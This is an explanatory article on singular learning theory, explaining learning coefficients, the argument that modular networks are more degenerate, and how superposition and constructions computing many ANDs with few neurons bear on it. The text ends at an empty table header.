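# Superposition and the argument that modular networks are more degenerate

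## What are degeneracy, modularity and superposition?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the function fits data. Usually many settings fit about equally well. According to one argument from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, training should tend to produce networks built from weakly interacting parts, because more of their parameters are free to vary. But trained networks seem to use the same neurons for many unrelated features of their input, which researchers call superposition, and it is unclear whether the argument still holds in that case.

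Researchers use arguments of this kind to predict which solution training will produce. Two networks can have the same training error but work by different internal mechanisms. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that a test drawn from the same distribution as the training data cannot distinguish them. They may still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The predictions also matter for interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, because if training tends to produce separable parts, researchers can hope to study those parts one at a time.

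### Free directions and the learning coefficient

Each setting of a network's N parameters is a point in an N-dimensional parameter space, and the loss L measures how badly the network does on the data at that point. A free direction is a direction in this space along which the loss stays the same. Some free directions come from the architecture. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights into the neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. This freedom exists at every solution, so it favours none of them. Other free directions depend on the solution. If a column of one weight matrix is zero, one neuron has no effect on the next layer, and the weights into that neuron can take any value. Degeneracy is the extent to which parameters can change in these ways with little or no effect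 on what the network does.

Singular learning theory measures degeneracy by volume. Shift the loss so that its minimum is zero, and let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space where the loss is below ε. The region shrinks as ε does, and the learning coefficient λ gives the rate:

λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε · d/dε log V(ε)

If V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ, this formula gives the exponent λ. For example, with a single parameter w and loss L = w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2√ε and λ = 1/2.

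The mathematician Daniel Murfet gives a larger example in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview. Suppose a network has ten parameters, and the loss near its minimum is a sum of eight squares, so that two parameters do not affect it. The low-loss region is an eight-dimensional ball of radius √ε, stretched along the two free dimensions. Its volume is proportional to (√ε)⁸ = ε⁴, so λ = 4, which is half the number of parameters that affect the loss. In general, when the loss is quadratic in some of a network's N parameters and does not depend on the other N_free, λ = (N − N_free)/2. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution.

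Counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards can give the wrong answer, though it is simpler than measuring volume. Levine's example is L = a²b². When both parameters are zero, either can move alone without changing the loss, but the loss rises if both move. The zero-loss set is therefore a cross. All second derivatives vanish at its centre, so the count there is zero, as if neither parameter mattered. But the volume V(ε) is proportional to √ε · log(1/ε) for small ε, so λ = 1/2, which is equivalent to one parameter's worth of constraint.

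A large network's loss has many minima, so researchers mostly use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of one solution.

### Why a lower coefficient should win

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a spread of initial plausibility over parameter space, and after n data points it multiplies the plausibility of each setting by a factor of e^(−nL). Settings whose loss exceeds the local minimum by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their weight. What remains around a given solution is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of the total weight near the solution gives its free energy, to leading order:

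F ≈ nL + λ log n

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. If solutions a and b have comparable loss, their free energies differ by about (λ_a − λ_b) log n. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this relation to grokking, the late and sudden improvement of some networks on unseen data. If the coefficients are 4 and 5 and there are 10,000 data points, the solution with the coefficient of 4, the more degenerate one, has about 10,000 times as much posterior probability as the other, up to constant factors. Under the theory's conditions it also generalises better, since the expected error on new data is about λ/n.

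All this assumes that the solutions have equal loss. In the same example, the less degenerate solution has a penalty of log 10,000, or about 9.2, which a loss advantage of 0.00092 per data point would cancel. With enough data, any fixed advantage in loss outweighs the penalty, because nL grows faster than log n. A network that uses superposition to represent more features usually has lower loss, so it could be less degenerate than a modular network and still have a higher posterior probability.

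However, engineers train large networks by stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on small batches of data. Murfet acknowledges in the interview that no rigorous argument yet shows that the Bayesian predictions apply to this process. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little prior reason to expect gradient descent to tend toward degenerate solutions, but growing empirical evidence that it does.

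Larsson also offers a possible mechanism. He studies how an idealised gradient descent, with equally strong noise in every direction, drifts along the set of zero-loss parameters. His candidate for the limiting motion is pulled towards regions of lower λ, and the pull grows without bound close to them. He does not prove convergence to that limit, and his result requires an analytic loss (one that a power series describes near every point), which excludes ReLU networks. The claim that ordinary training favours low λ therefore has some support but is still an assumption.

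### The loss scale

The limit ε → 0 registers only exact degeneracy, and trained networks rarely have a parameter that makes precisely no difference. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted the theory in two ways. They first replaced the training loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of a reference network on the n training inputs:

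L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Here θ* is the trained network's parameters and θ is any alternative setting. The behavioural loss is zero at θ* by construction, so its learning coefficient makes sense even if training stopped short of a minimum. The behavioural loss also distinguishes between networks that have the same average training loss but give different outputs. Matching the outputs is a stricter condition than matching the training loss, so the behavioural loss has a learning coefficient at least as high as that of the training loss.

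Their other change was to stop before the limit. They fix a loss scale ε, the largest increase in loss at which two parameter settings still count as doing the same thing, and define

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

Twice this quantity, computed for the behavioural loss, is the effective parameter count: the number of parameters that matter at that scale.

They illustrate the idea with one parameter and the loss L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Let c = 0.1, so that L(w) = 0.01w² + w⁴. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001, or c⁴. Well above that loss the quartic term dominates. The low-loss interval then has length of about 2ε^(1/4), which makes λ(ε) about 1/4. Well below it the quadratic term dominates, the length is about 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) is about 1/2. (Bushnaq and colleagues print the crossover as c^(1/4), but the terms balance at c⁴.) Solving for the interval exactly gives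 these values:

| Loss scale ε | Low-loss interval | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | −0.31 to 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | −0.079 to 0.079 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | −0.010 to 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The same parameter counts as half a parameter at a coarse scale and as a whole one at a fine scale. How to choose ε is an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing it to suit the research question. For example, someone who trains several networks from different random starting points could set ε near the variation between them. The choice matters a lot for superposition because the interference between features tends to be small but nonzero, like the c²w² term, so two parts of a network might look independent at one scale and entangled at another.

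### Modules and circuits

A module is a set of parameters and activations (the values that neurons take on a particular input) that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the network. In the extreme case, a network consists of two unconnected halves, each with its own inputs and outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that modular networks should be more degenerate, all else equal, because free directions in separate modules do not interfere with each other.

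A circuit is a part of the network's computation that carries out one function, such as detecting that a sentence has a plural subject. Unlike a module, which is defined by how weakly it is connected to the rest of the network, a circuit is defined by what it does. Circuits may also be modules, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose a way to find them if they are. But a circuit may instead share neurons with many other circuits, which makes its boundary much harder to draw.

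### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. In a layer with two neurons, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other. Superposition means representing more features than the layer has neurons, by using directions that are not all at right angles.

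The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features in two dimensions. The features' directions have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to one another, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. Each feature's reading is the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, and a ReLU then sets negative readings to zero. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2 before the ReLU and 1, 0 and 0 after it, so recovery is perfect. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty input.

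With two features active at strength 1, the raw readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout identifies the right features but halves their strength. This unwanted effect of one feature on another is called interference. Here the error comes from the simple readout, since the information is still there. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses red, green and blue as the three features and shows that a point in the plane determines the colour uniquely as long as at most two of them are present. If all three can be present, a dark red and a salmon pink share the same point.

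Packing is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs. If each of the three features is active independently with probability p, and with strength 1, the triangle has an expected squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and always reporting the third as absent has an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01, the triangle's error is about 0.00015, while the alternative's is 0.01, about 66 times as large. At p = 0.5, the triangle is slightly worse.

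Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network represented only the two most important features. With sparser inputs, it began to represent others as well. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network arranged them in a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues explained these results as a trade-off between the benefit of representing another feature and the error caused by interference. They conjectured that real networks noisily imitate much larger, sparser ones, but said it was very unclear how far the toy results would generalise.

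Shi and colleagues have since tightened the definition, requiring both that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A neuron that responds to several features is not enough to establish superposition. If two features lie along orthogonal directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. How thoroughly language models mix features across neurons is also in some doubt. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express activations as combinations of a few directions. Researchers have to measure the extent of superposition in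 a large model directly, because toy models show only that it can arise.

### Storing features and computing with them

The triangle and the pentagon only store features for a later readout. A network can store many more features than it has dimensions because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Computation in superposition is harder because the network must compute more new nonlinear functions of its features than it has neurons.

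Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute value of each of its input features. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a layer of 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing neurons between them. They gave a layer of this size 100 features, and when the inputs were sparse enough, the trained network used shared neurons to compute the absolute values, with some error.

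For longer computations, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in superposition 2*, model each circuit as a small network and embed many of them in one large network. They estimate that the number of circuits that fit grows only with the square of the large network's width, while the number of features it can store grows exponentially. One reason is that every circuit needs weights as well as activations. An inactive circuit's activations can be zero, but its weights remain and can pass on stray signals from active circuits.

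Free directions are directions in the space of those same weights. When several circuits share a neuron, changing the weights that feed it can alter all of them, so a change that is harmless to one circuit may disturb the others.

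## Why would weakly interacting modules make a network more degenerate?

In a network with two free directions, moving along one can stop the other from being free, so the network does not always have twice the freedom of a network with one. Bushnaq and colleagues base their argument on this fact when they claim that modular networks are more degenerate.

### A plane and a cross

Bushnaq and colleagues start with two simple losses. The first is L = w₁², for a network with three parameters. The loss is zero whenever w₁ is zero, whatever the values of w₂ and w₃, so the zero-loss set is a plane. The learning coefficient is 1/2 and the effective parameter count is 1. They define the degrees of freedom as the number of parameters minus the effective parameter count, which here is 3 − 1 = 2.

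Now suppose the network has two parameters and the loss is L = w₁²w₂², the cross of Levine's example. Once w₁ has moved from the centre to 0.5, the loss is 0.25w₂², and w₂ is no longer free. The effective parameter count is again 1, so the network has 2 − 1 = 1 degree of freedom, even though it has two free directions at the centre. Bushnaq and colleagues call free directions "interacting" if moving along one affects whether the others remain free.

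Interaction can also be partial. *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (Sato and Watanabe, 2019) lists rules for combining learning coefficients. One is that the product of two losses with no shared parameters has the smaller of their two learning coefficients. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the factors have coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and the effective parameter count is 1/2. The two free directions then provide 1.5 degrees of freedom.

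Suppose both parameters range from −1 to 1 and the loss scale ε is 0.0001. If neither parameter affected the loss, the whole square would have low loss. Only 1% of it does with L = w₁², compared with 5.6% for the cross, L = w₁²w₂². The cross has more low-loss area because its volume contains the extra factor log(1/ε). *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives the general rule for products of powers, which is that logarithmic factors appear when several parameters tie for the smallest coefficient. These factors grow too slowly to change λ, but at realistic loss scales they partly offset the volume lost to interaction.

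### Two modules with nothing between them

Consider a network that consists of two parallel modules, M₁ and M₂. Each has its own inputs, and the network's output is simply the two modules' outputs side by side. Bushnaq and colleagues assign every direction in activation space to one module or the other. They then divide the parameters into three groups:

- θ₁, the parameters that govern interactions between activations inside M₁
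- θ₂, the same for M₂
- θ₁↔₂, the parameters that govern interactions between an activation in M₁ and one in M₂

If nothing passes between the modules, θ₁↔₂ is zero. As long as it stays at zero, the behavioural loss is a sum of two terms with no parameters in common:

L_B = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂)

Bushnaq and colleagues state that the modules' degrees of freedom then add up, but they leave out the calculation. It is short. The Bayesian weight near a solution is the integral of e^(−nL) over the parameters. Because the loss is a sum of separate terms, the integral is a product of one integral over θ₁ and one over θ₂. These are proportional to n^(−λ₁) and n^(−λ₂), ignoring logarithmic factors, so their product is proportional to n^(−(λ₁+λ₂)). The learning coefficient of the whole is therefore λ₁ + λ₂, which Sato and Watanabe list as the sum rule. If the modules have N₁ and N₂ parameters, the number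 of degrees of freedom is

N₁ + N₂ − 2(λ₁ + λ₂) = (N₁ − 2λ₁) + (N₂ − 2λ₂)

For example, let M₁ have parameters w₁ and w₂ and loss w₁², and let M₂ have parameters w₃ and w₄ and loss w₃². Both w₂ and w₄ can vary freely, whatever the other's value, so the network has two degrees of freedom, and its λ is 1. Suppose a connection between the modules adds the term w₂²w₄² to the loss. Either parameter can still vary freely while the other is zero, but the loss rises if both are nonzero. By the sum and product rules, λ rises to 3/2, and one degree of freedom is left.

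### Mediating variables

Modules in a real network would usually exchange some information. Suppose that some activations in M₁, called the mediating variables v₁, …, v_m, affect M₂. A free direction in M₁ may leave M₁'s own output unchanged but alter a mediating variable, and then it can disturb M₂. Only the free directions in M₁ that leave every mediating variable unchanged are certain not to interact with those in M₂.

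To count these directions, Bushnaq and colleagues define a constrained loss for M₁, which adds a penalty for any change in a mediating variable on the n training inputs:

L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₓ (vᵢ(θ₁*, x) − vᵢ(θ₁, x))²

Here θ₁* is the trained setting. The added terms are never negative, so they can raise the learning coefficient but not lower it. Each mediating variable therefore tends to remove some freedom from M₁.

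Using the loss with the plane as an example, let M₁ have three parameters and the loss w₁², so that w₂ and w₃ are free. Suppose M₂ depends on one mediating variable, and changing w₂ shifts this variable by the same amount on every input. The constrained loss is then w₁² + w₂², and M₁ has one degree of freedom instead of two. If another mediating variable shifts with w₃, the constrained loss is w₁² + w₂² + w₃², and M₁ has no degrees of freedom.

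But if the other variable also shifts only with w₂, the constrained loss is w₁² + 2w₂², which has the same learning coefficient as w₁² + w₂². Sato and Watanabe prove more generally that adding a squared term leaves the coefficient unchanged if the new term is never larger than the sum of the existing terms. So the increase in the learning coefficient depends on how many independent constraints the mediating variables impose, which may be fewer than the number of variables.

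Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that, with θ₁↔₂ fixed at its trained value, the effective parameter count of the whole network is twice the sum of the coefficients of L₁,C and L₂. It is safer to treat this figure as an upper limit, because if M₂ responds smoothly to the mediating variables, keeping L₁,C and L₂ small is enough to keep the network's loss small but may not be necessary. For example, M₁ might add a constant to a mediating variable while a bias in M₂ falls by enough to cancel it. Both L₁,C and L₂ would rise, but the network's output would not change. Interacting modules may therefore have some freedom that the constrained loss does not measure.

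The derivation also assumes that influence runs only from M₁ to M₂. If it runs both ways, M₂ needs a constrained loss of its own.

### The cost of a weak coupling

So far we have assumed that a mediating variable either affects M₂ or does not. In a trained network, the strength of the effect varies continuously, so Bushnaq and colleagues extend the argument to couplings of different strengths.

Let a single weight w connect a mediating variable v to M₂. If v shifts by a small amount δ, the input to M₂ shifts by wδ, and the loss rises by roughly w²δ². To keep the rise below the loss scale ε, δ must be smaller than √ε/w. A weaker coupling allows v to move further. If w is no larger than √ε, v can shift by a whole unit without raising the loss above ε, and the constraint has effectively disappeared. (This takes one unit as the typical range of v.)

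Now let γ̃ be the number of degrees of freedom that the constraint removes when w = 1. Each one multiplies the volume of low-loss parameters by about √ε, so together they multiply it by (√ε)^γ̃. With a weaker coupling the factor is (√ε/w)^γ̃. The cost γ of the weaker coupling is the number of full-strength degrees of freedom that would shrink the volume by the same factor:

(√ε)^γ = (√ε/w)^γ̃

Taking logarithms and solving for γ gives the formula of Bushnaq and colleagues:

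γ = (1 − 2 log w / log ε) γ̃

This holds for w between √ε and 1, and the cost is zero for any smaller w. At ε = 0.0001, where √ε = 0.01, it gives these values:

| Coupling strength w | Largest allowed shift in v | Cost γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | γ̃ |
| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.74 γ̃ |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 γ̃ |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.24 γ̃ |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Two couplings of strength 0.1 through independent mediating variables therefore reduce degeneracy as much as one coupling of strength 1. Bushnaq and colleagues measure each strength in units of √ε and add the logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the strengths. In those units a coupling of 0.1 has strength 10 and a coupling of 1 has strength 100, and 10 × 10 = 100, so several moderately weak connections can couple two modules as strongly as one strong connection. Adding the strengths themselves would make the pair equivalent to one coupling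 of 0.2, which reduces degeneracy by only 0.65 γ̃.

How much a coupling reduces freedom also depends on the loss scale ε. A coupling of 0.1 removes nothing at ε = 0.01, half of γ̃ at ε = 0.0001 and three quarters of γ̃ at ε = 0.00000001. In the limit ε → 0, every nonzero coupling removes the full γ̃, so a weak interaction leaves more freedom than a strong one only at a finite loss scale.

The formula does not quite match the definition of the effective parameter count, which is twice the rate at which log V(ε) changes with log ε. If w stays fixed while ε varies, dividing by w changes the volume but not this rate. At ε = 0.0001, couplings of 0.1 and 1 therefore both add the full γ̃ to the count, and this contribution drops to zero only around w = √ε. Bushnaq and colleagues get the gradual formula because they write w as ε^k and keep k fixed, so w shrinks along with ε. Their γ is better understood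 as a measure of the total volume lost, converted into a number of parameters.

Total volume is arguably the better quantity for predicting what training will find, because the posterior probability near a solution depends on the volume itself. *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire AI, takes the fraction of the prior's volume that reproduces a given function to within a tolerance, and treats minus the logarithm of that fraction as the number of bits needed to specify the function. With γ̃ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, a coupling of 1 requires about 6.6 bits by this measure, and a coupling of 0.1 requires about 3.3.

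Bushnaq and colleagues also use the formula to derive a method for finding modules. They represent the network as a graph of interacting activations and look for the division that minimises the sum of the logarithms of the cut couplings, each measured relative to √ε. If circuits are modules, this method should find them.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that more modular networks have a lower effective parameter count when all else is equal. A particular non-modular network can still be more degenerate than a modular one, and modularity might raise the effective parameter count for some unrelated reason.

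The argument also assumes that the parameters between the modules, θ₁↔₂, stay fixed. Varying them could add free directions, which might interact with those inside the modules, and the argument doesn't estimate how many there would be. This leaves out many parameters. If a fully connected layer divides into two equal modules, half of its weights run between them, and with ten equal modules, 90% do. Setting these weights to zero doesn't make them free, because moving a weight between two active neurons away from zero usually lets through a signal that changes the output.

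Bushnaq and colleagues have not counted this freedom, so they say they cannot confidently conclude that networks with more separate modules have lower effective parameter counts overall. There might be far more non-modular solutions, and the best of them might have both the lowest loss and the lowest effective parameter count. However, they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an advantage that offsets the one they describe for modular networks.

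A network might use fewer effective parameters if its tasks share computations than if its modules are separate. Suppose that two tasks need the same intermediate quantity, and that computing it takes 100 effective parameters. Two separate modules would each have to compute it, using 200 in total. A network that computes it once and passes the result to both tasks would use 100, plus those needed for the couplings. A defender of the modularity argument could reply that the shared computation is a third module with one mediating variable. That seems right when the shared part is small and well defined, but less convincing when many computations share many parts.

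Real networks may also lack modular solutions with low loss, and greater degeneracy would not make up for a bad enough fit. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) gives some evidence that modularity and low loss can conflict. In its experiments, small networks with too few parameters for their task trained under noise that encourages modular connections. Stronger noise made the connections more modular but raised the test loss, measured with the noise switched off. Part of this increase may have occurred because the noise also disrupts gradient descent, and larger networks might be able to become modular without losing accuracy.

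There is some evidence that training favours modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues cite Filan and others, who found that image networks had more modular weights after training than comparable random networks. But that result does not show that degeneracy is the cause. Biologists have proposed other explanations for modularity in evolved networks, including the resources needed to maintain connections and environments whose demands change one part at a time.

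### Four assumptions that superposition puts in question

Bushnaq and colleagues did not build superposition into this framework. They suggest that connecting the two might require a description with more directions than a layer has neurons. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* summarizes this work and a follow-up that tested a related method on language models. In it, they explain that they left superposition out of that method to start with the simplest version of the theory. A reader commenting on the summary saw a tension between superposition and singular learning theory, because degeneracy suggests that the weights need fewer directions than the layer provides, while superposition suggests that the activations need more. The reader thought both could be true, but only if the network had a rather special and possibly fragile relationship to its data.

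The modularity argument depends on four assumptions that may fail in a network with superposition:

1. Each activation direction belongs to one module. A layer with D neurons has D independent directions, so at most D modules can each have a direction of their own. If the number of circuits grows with the square of the width, as Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate, a wide enough network contains more circuits than that. Some of them must then overlap, and it is no longer clear which parameters lie inside a module and which lie between modules.

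2. There are few mediating variables. Two modules joined by a handful of activations lose only a little freedom. But when circuits share neurons, any activation in one circuit may leak into the others. A hundred circuits form 4,950 pairs, and each pair is a possible source of constraints.

3. Couplings are individually below the threshold √ε, and this is enough to make them harmless. At ε = 0.0001, a coupling of 0.01 costs nothing according to the formula, however many such couplings there are. But suppose that 100 mediating variables, each with a coupling of 0.01, all shift by one unit. If they affect 100 different outputs, the loss rises by 0.01, which is 100 times the loss scale. If they all push the same output in the same direction, it rises by 1.

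4. The constraints are independent, so that their costs add. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves expect this to hold only roughly. In superposition it can fail badly, and in a way that reduces the damage. If a layer of 40 neurons represents 100 features as linear combinations of its activations, then fixing 40 independent features also fixes the activations of all the neurons. The other 60 features cannot change either, so preserving them adds no further cost.

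## How can a layer compute more functions than it has neurons?

A layer can compute more functions than it has neurons if each neuron contributes to many functions and each function draws on several neurons. The simplest example is computing logical ANDs. Suppose a layer receives m Boolean features, each on (1) or off (0), and must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features give 499,500 ANDs. One ReLU neuron can compute one AND exactly, since a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1), but a layer that works this way needs a neuron for every pair.

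ANDs are a good test case because the other two-input logic gates can be written in terms of them. For example, a OR b = a + b − (a AND b), and a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues prove that far fewer neurons are enough when the features are sparse, meaning that at most s are on at once. They count an AND as computed if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons comes within ε of the correct value on every allowed input. This is stricter than requiring a threshold that separates true from false. They show that two features can each pass the weaker threshold test even though no single further layer makes their AND pass it. They prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't prove that training finds them.

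### Twenty-eight ANDs from fourteen neurons

Hänni and colleagues connect features to neurons at random, but a regular arrangement that works the same way is small enough to check by hand. Eight features sit at the corners of a cube, and each of 14 neurons is connected to a different group of four corners: the six faces, the six rectangles that cut diagonally through the cube, and the two tetrahedra formed by alternate corners. Each neuron adds up its four features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only if at least two of its features are on.

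Any two corners lie together in exactly three groups, and any three corners lie together in exactly one. To read the AND of two features, average the three neurons they share. Suppose that A and B are on and the other six features are off:

- For A AND B, all three shared neurons output 1, so the reading is 1.
- For A AND X, where X is off, one of the three shared neurons also connects to B. It outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the reading is 1/3.
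- For X AND Y, where both are off, the reading is 1/3 if A, B, X and Y form a group, and 0 otherwise.

The reading for the correct AND is 1 and the other 27 readings are 1/3 or less, so 14 neurons have computed 28 functions. But this depends on sparsity. With three features on, the reading for A AND X rises to 2/3, and with four on it reaches 1, the same as for a correct AND.

### Random sparse codes

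In the general construction, each feature connects to each of the layer's D neurons with a small probability p and a weight of 1. A feature's code is the set of neurons it connects to. Each neuron again subtracts 1 from its total input and applies a ReLU. The reading for a pair of features is the average output of the neurons that both connect to.

Let D = 10,000, p = 0.05 and m = 1,000. Each feature then connects to about 500 neurons, each pair shares about 25, and a third feature connects to about 5% of those 25. If A, B and C are on and everything else is off, the expected readings are:

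| AND | Correct value | Expected reading | Shared neurons that cause the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 1.05 | Those that also connect to C |
| A AND X | 0 | 0.10 | Those that also connect to B or C |
| X AND Y | 0 | 0.007 | Those that also connect to at least two of A, B and C |

The errors are all positive, so they do not cancel. Averaging reduces them only because it combines a few wrong neurons with many correct ones. The largest error on a pair that should read 0 is about (s − 1)p. For each pair to share r neurons, p must be √(r/D), which makes the error about (s − 1)√(r/D). Making the layer four times as wide therefore halves the error.

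The number of features affects this error only through r. A pair shares 25 neurons on average in the example, but about 100 of the 499,500 pairs would share fewer than ten, and a third feature could easily connect to several of those few neurons. Hänni and colleagues therefore let each pair share about (log m)⁴ neurons, which makes it very likely that every pair is close to the average. They need a width on the order of (log m)⁸/ε², which grows far more slowly than the number of pairs.

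This result concerns very large m. With natural logarithms, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the formula gives more neurons than there are pairs until m reaches almost 400,000. The proof does not try to make the logarithmic factors small, so it is little help in estimating how many neurons a layer of ordinary size could save.

In this example, each neuron connects to about 50 features, so it contributes to the readings of about 1,225 pairs. Changing one of its weights can alter many of these readings, but each changes by only about 1/25 of the change in the neuron's output.

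Hänni and colleagues show that a layer with random weights drawn from a normal distribution can compute the same functions without sparse wiring. Their readout for a pair counts a neuron positively if its weights from the two features have the same sign, and negatively if the signs differ. When both features are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the neurons counted positively have larger outputs on average. When either feature is off, the two groups of neurons have the same average output. Here the errors do cancel, apart from a random remainder of about 1/√D.

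Hänni and colleagues take this as a sign that real networks may well contain such computations. It also means a researcher could read an AND from a layer even if the rest of the network never uses it. Since ANDs can be read from an untrained layer, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that training put it there.

### Packed inputs and error-correcting layers

So far each feature has had an input of its own. In a deep network, features usually arrive in superposition, and any linear reading of them contains some interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a standard result from geometry to show how small this can be. Scale the readings so that each feature contributes 1 to its own. For m features in D dimensions, the mean squared contribution of one feature to another's reading is then at least

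(m − D) / (D(m − 1))

For three features in two dimensions this is 1/4, so with any linear readout the typical interference is at least 1/2, which equals the size of the overlaps in the triangle of feature directions described earlier. When m is much larger than D, this lower bound is about 1/√D, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons.

One layer can tolerate errors of this size, but over many layers they may grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing an error-correcting layer after each layer that computes ANDs. It takes in a noisy version of the features and returns the same features with less noise, in three steps:

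1. It reads an approximate value for each feature.
2. It adds each value, with random signs, to about √(D/s) randomly chosen neurons, which become the feature's new code.
3. It rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

The first two steps are linear, so a single D × D matrix can perform both, and the network never needs a separate neuron for each feature. The rounding combines ReLUs into a staircase, one step of which is

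3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

This is exactly 0 when x is below 1/3 and 1 when x is above 2/3, so noise smaller than 1/3 disappears. For example, an input of 0.2 becomes 0, and an input of 0.9 becomes 1. The remaining error comes from active features whose new codes share a neuron, and it shifts each reading by about √(s/D).

The noise on each neuron limits how many features the layer can handle. If s is small, each neuron receives readings of about m/√D features. Each reading has an error of about 1/√D, and with random signs the errors add up to about √m/D^(3/4). The total stays small only if m is well below D^1.5. With 10,000 neurons and 100,000 features, it is about 0.32, close to the limit of 1/3. With a million features, which is D^1.5, it is about 1 and the rounding fails. So capacity grows with width roughly as D^1.5, but is lower than D^1.5 by constant and logarithmic factors.

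The resulting theorem concerns Boolean circuits, which are layers of logic gates rather than circuits inside a trained network. If a Boolean circuit has m gates in each layer and at most s of them are on at once, a network can emulate it with twice as many layers and a width of about m^(2/3)·s², up to logarithmic factors. The number of layers can be any polynomial in m, and the network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. For fixed s, a network of width D can therefore emulate Boolean circuits of width about D^1.5.

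Hänni and colleagues also state that one layer can compute all pairwise ANDs from packed inputs with about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. One of their theorems gives a width of only about √m for this task. But each neuron in the sparse construction again sums noisy readings of about m/√D features, so the noise estimate above applies and supports m^(2/3).

### Computing a chosen list of ANDs

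Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study a related task, in which the network must compute a particular list of m′ pairwise ANDs and pass the results on in superposition. They prove that a network with a constant number of layers and a width of the order of √m′ · log m′ can compute any such list without errors, provided at most two inputs are on. For a million ANDs, √m′ · log m′ is about 14,000, and the width is this number times a constant that they do not calculate. They extend the result to v active inputs, but the width then grows by a factor of about v · 2^v · log m. With ten active inputs, v · 2^v alone is 10,240.

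Adler and Shavit's main technique gives each AND, rather than each feature, a random code, which they call an output channel. Both of the AND's inputs connect to all the neurons in its code, so those neurons output 1 when both inputs are on. The network averages over the code, writes the result into a new code for the next layer, and applies a threshold that turns values below 1/4 into exactly 0 and values above 3/4 into exactly 1.

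Output channels work well if each input appears in few of the ANDs, up to about m′^(1/4), or 32 for a million ANDs. An input that appears in many more would connect to so many neurons that unrelated codes would overlap. Adler and Shavit give each of these inputs one code and reuse it for every pair, as Hänni and colleagues do. ANDs that combine the two kinds of input need a third method.

This is an existence result too, since an algorithm chooses the weights without any training. The algorithm draws the codes at random, tests the network on every pair of inputs, and starts again if any answer is wrong. (Adler and Shavit do cite later work that found output channels in small trained networks.)

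The two settings differ in several ways:

| | All pairs in one layer | Boolean circuit with many layers | Chosen list of ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|
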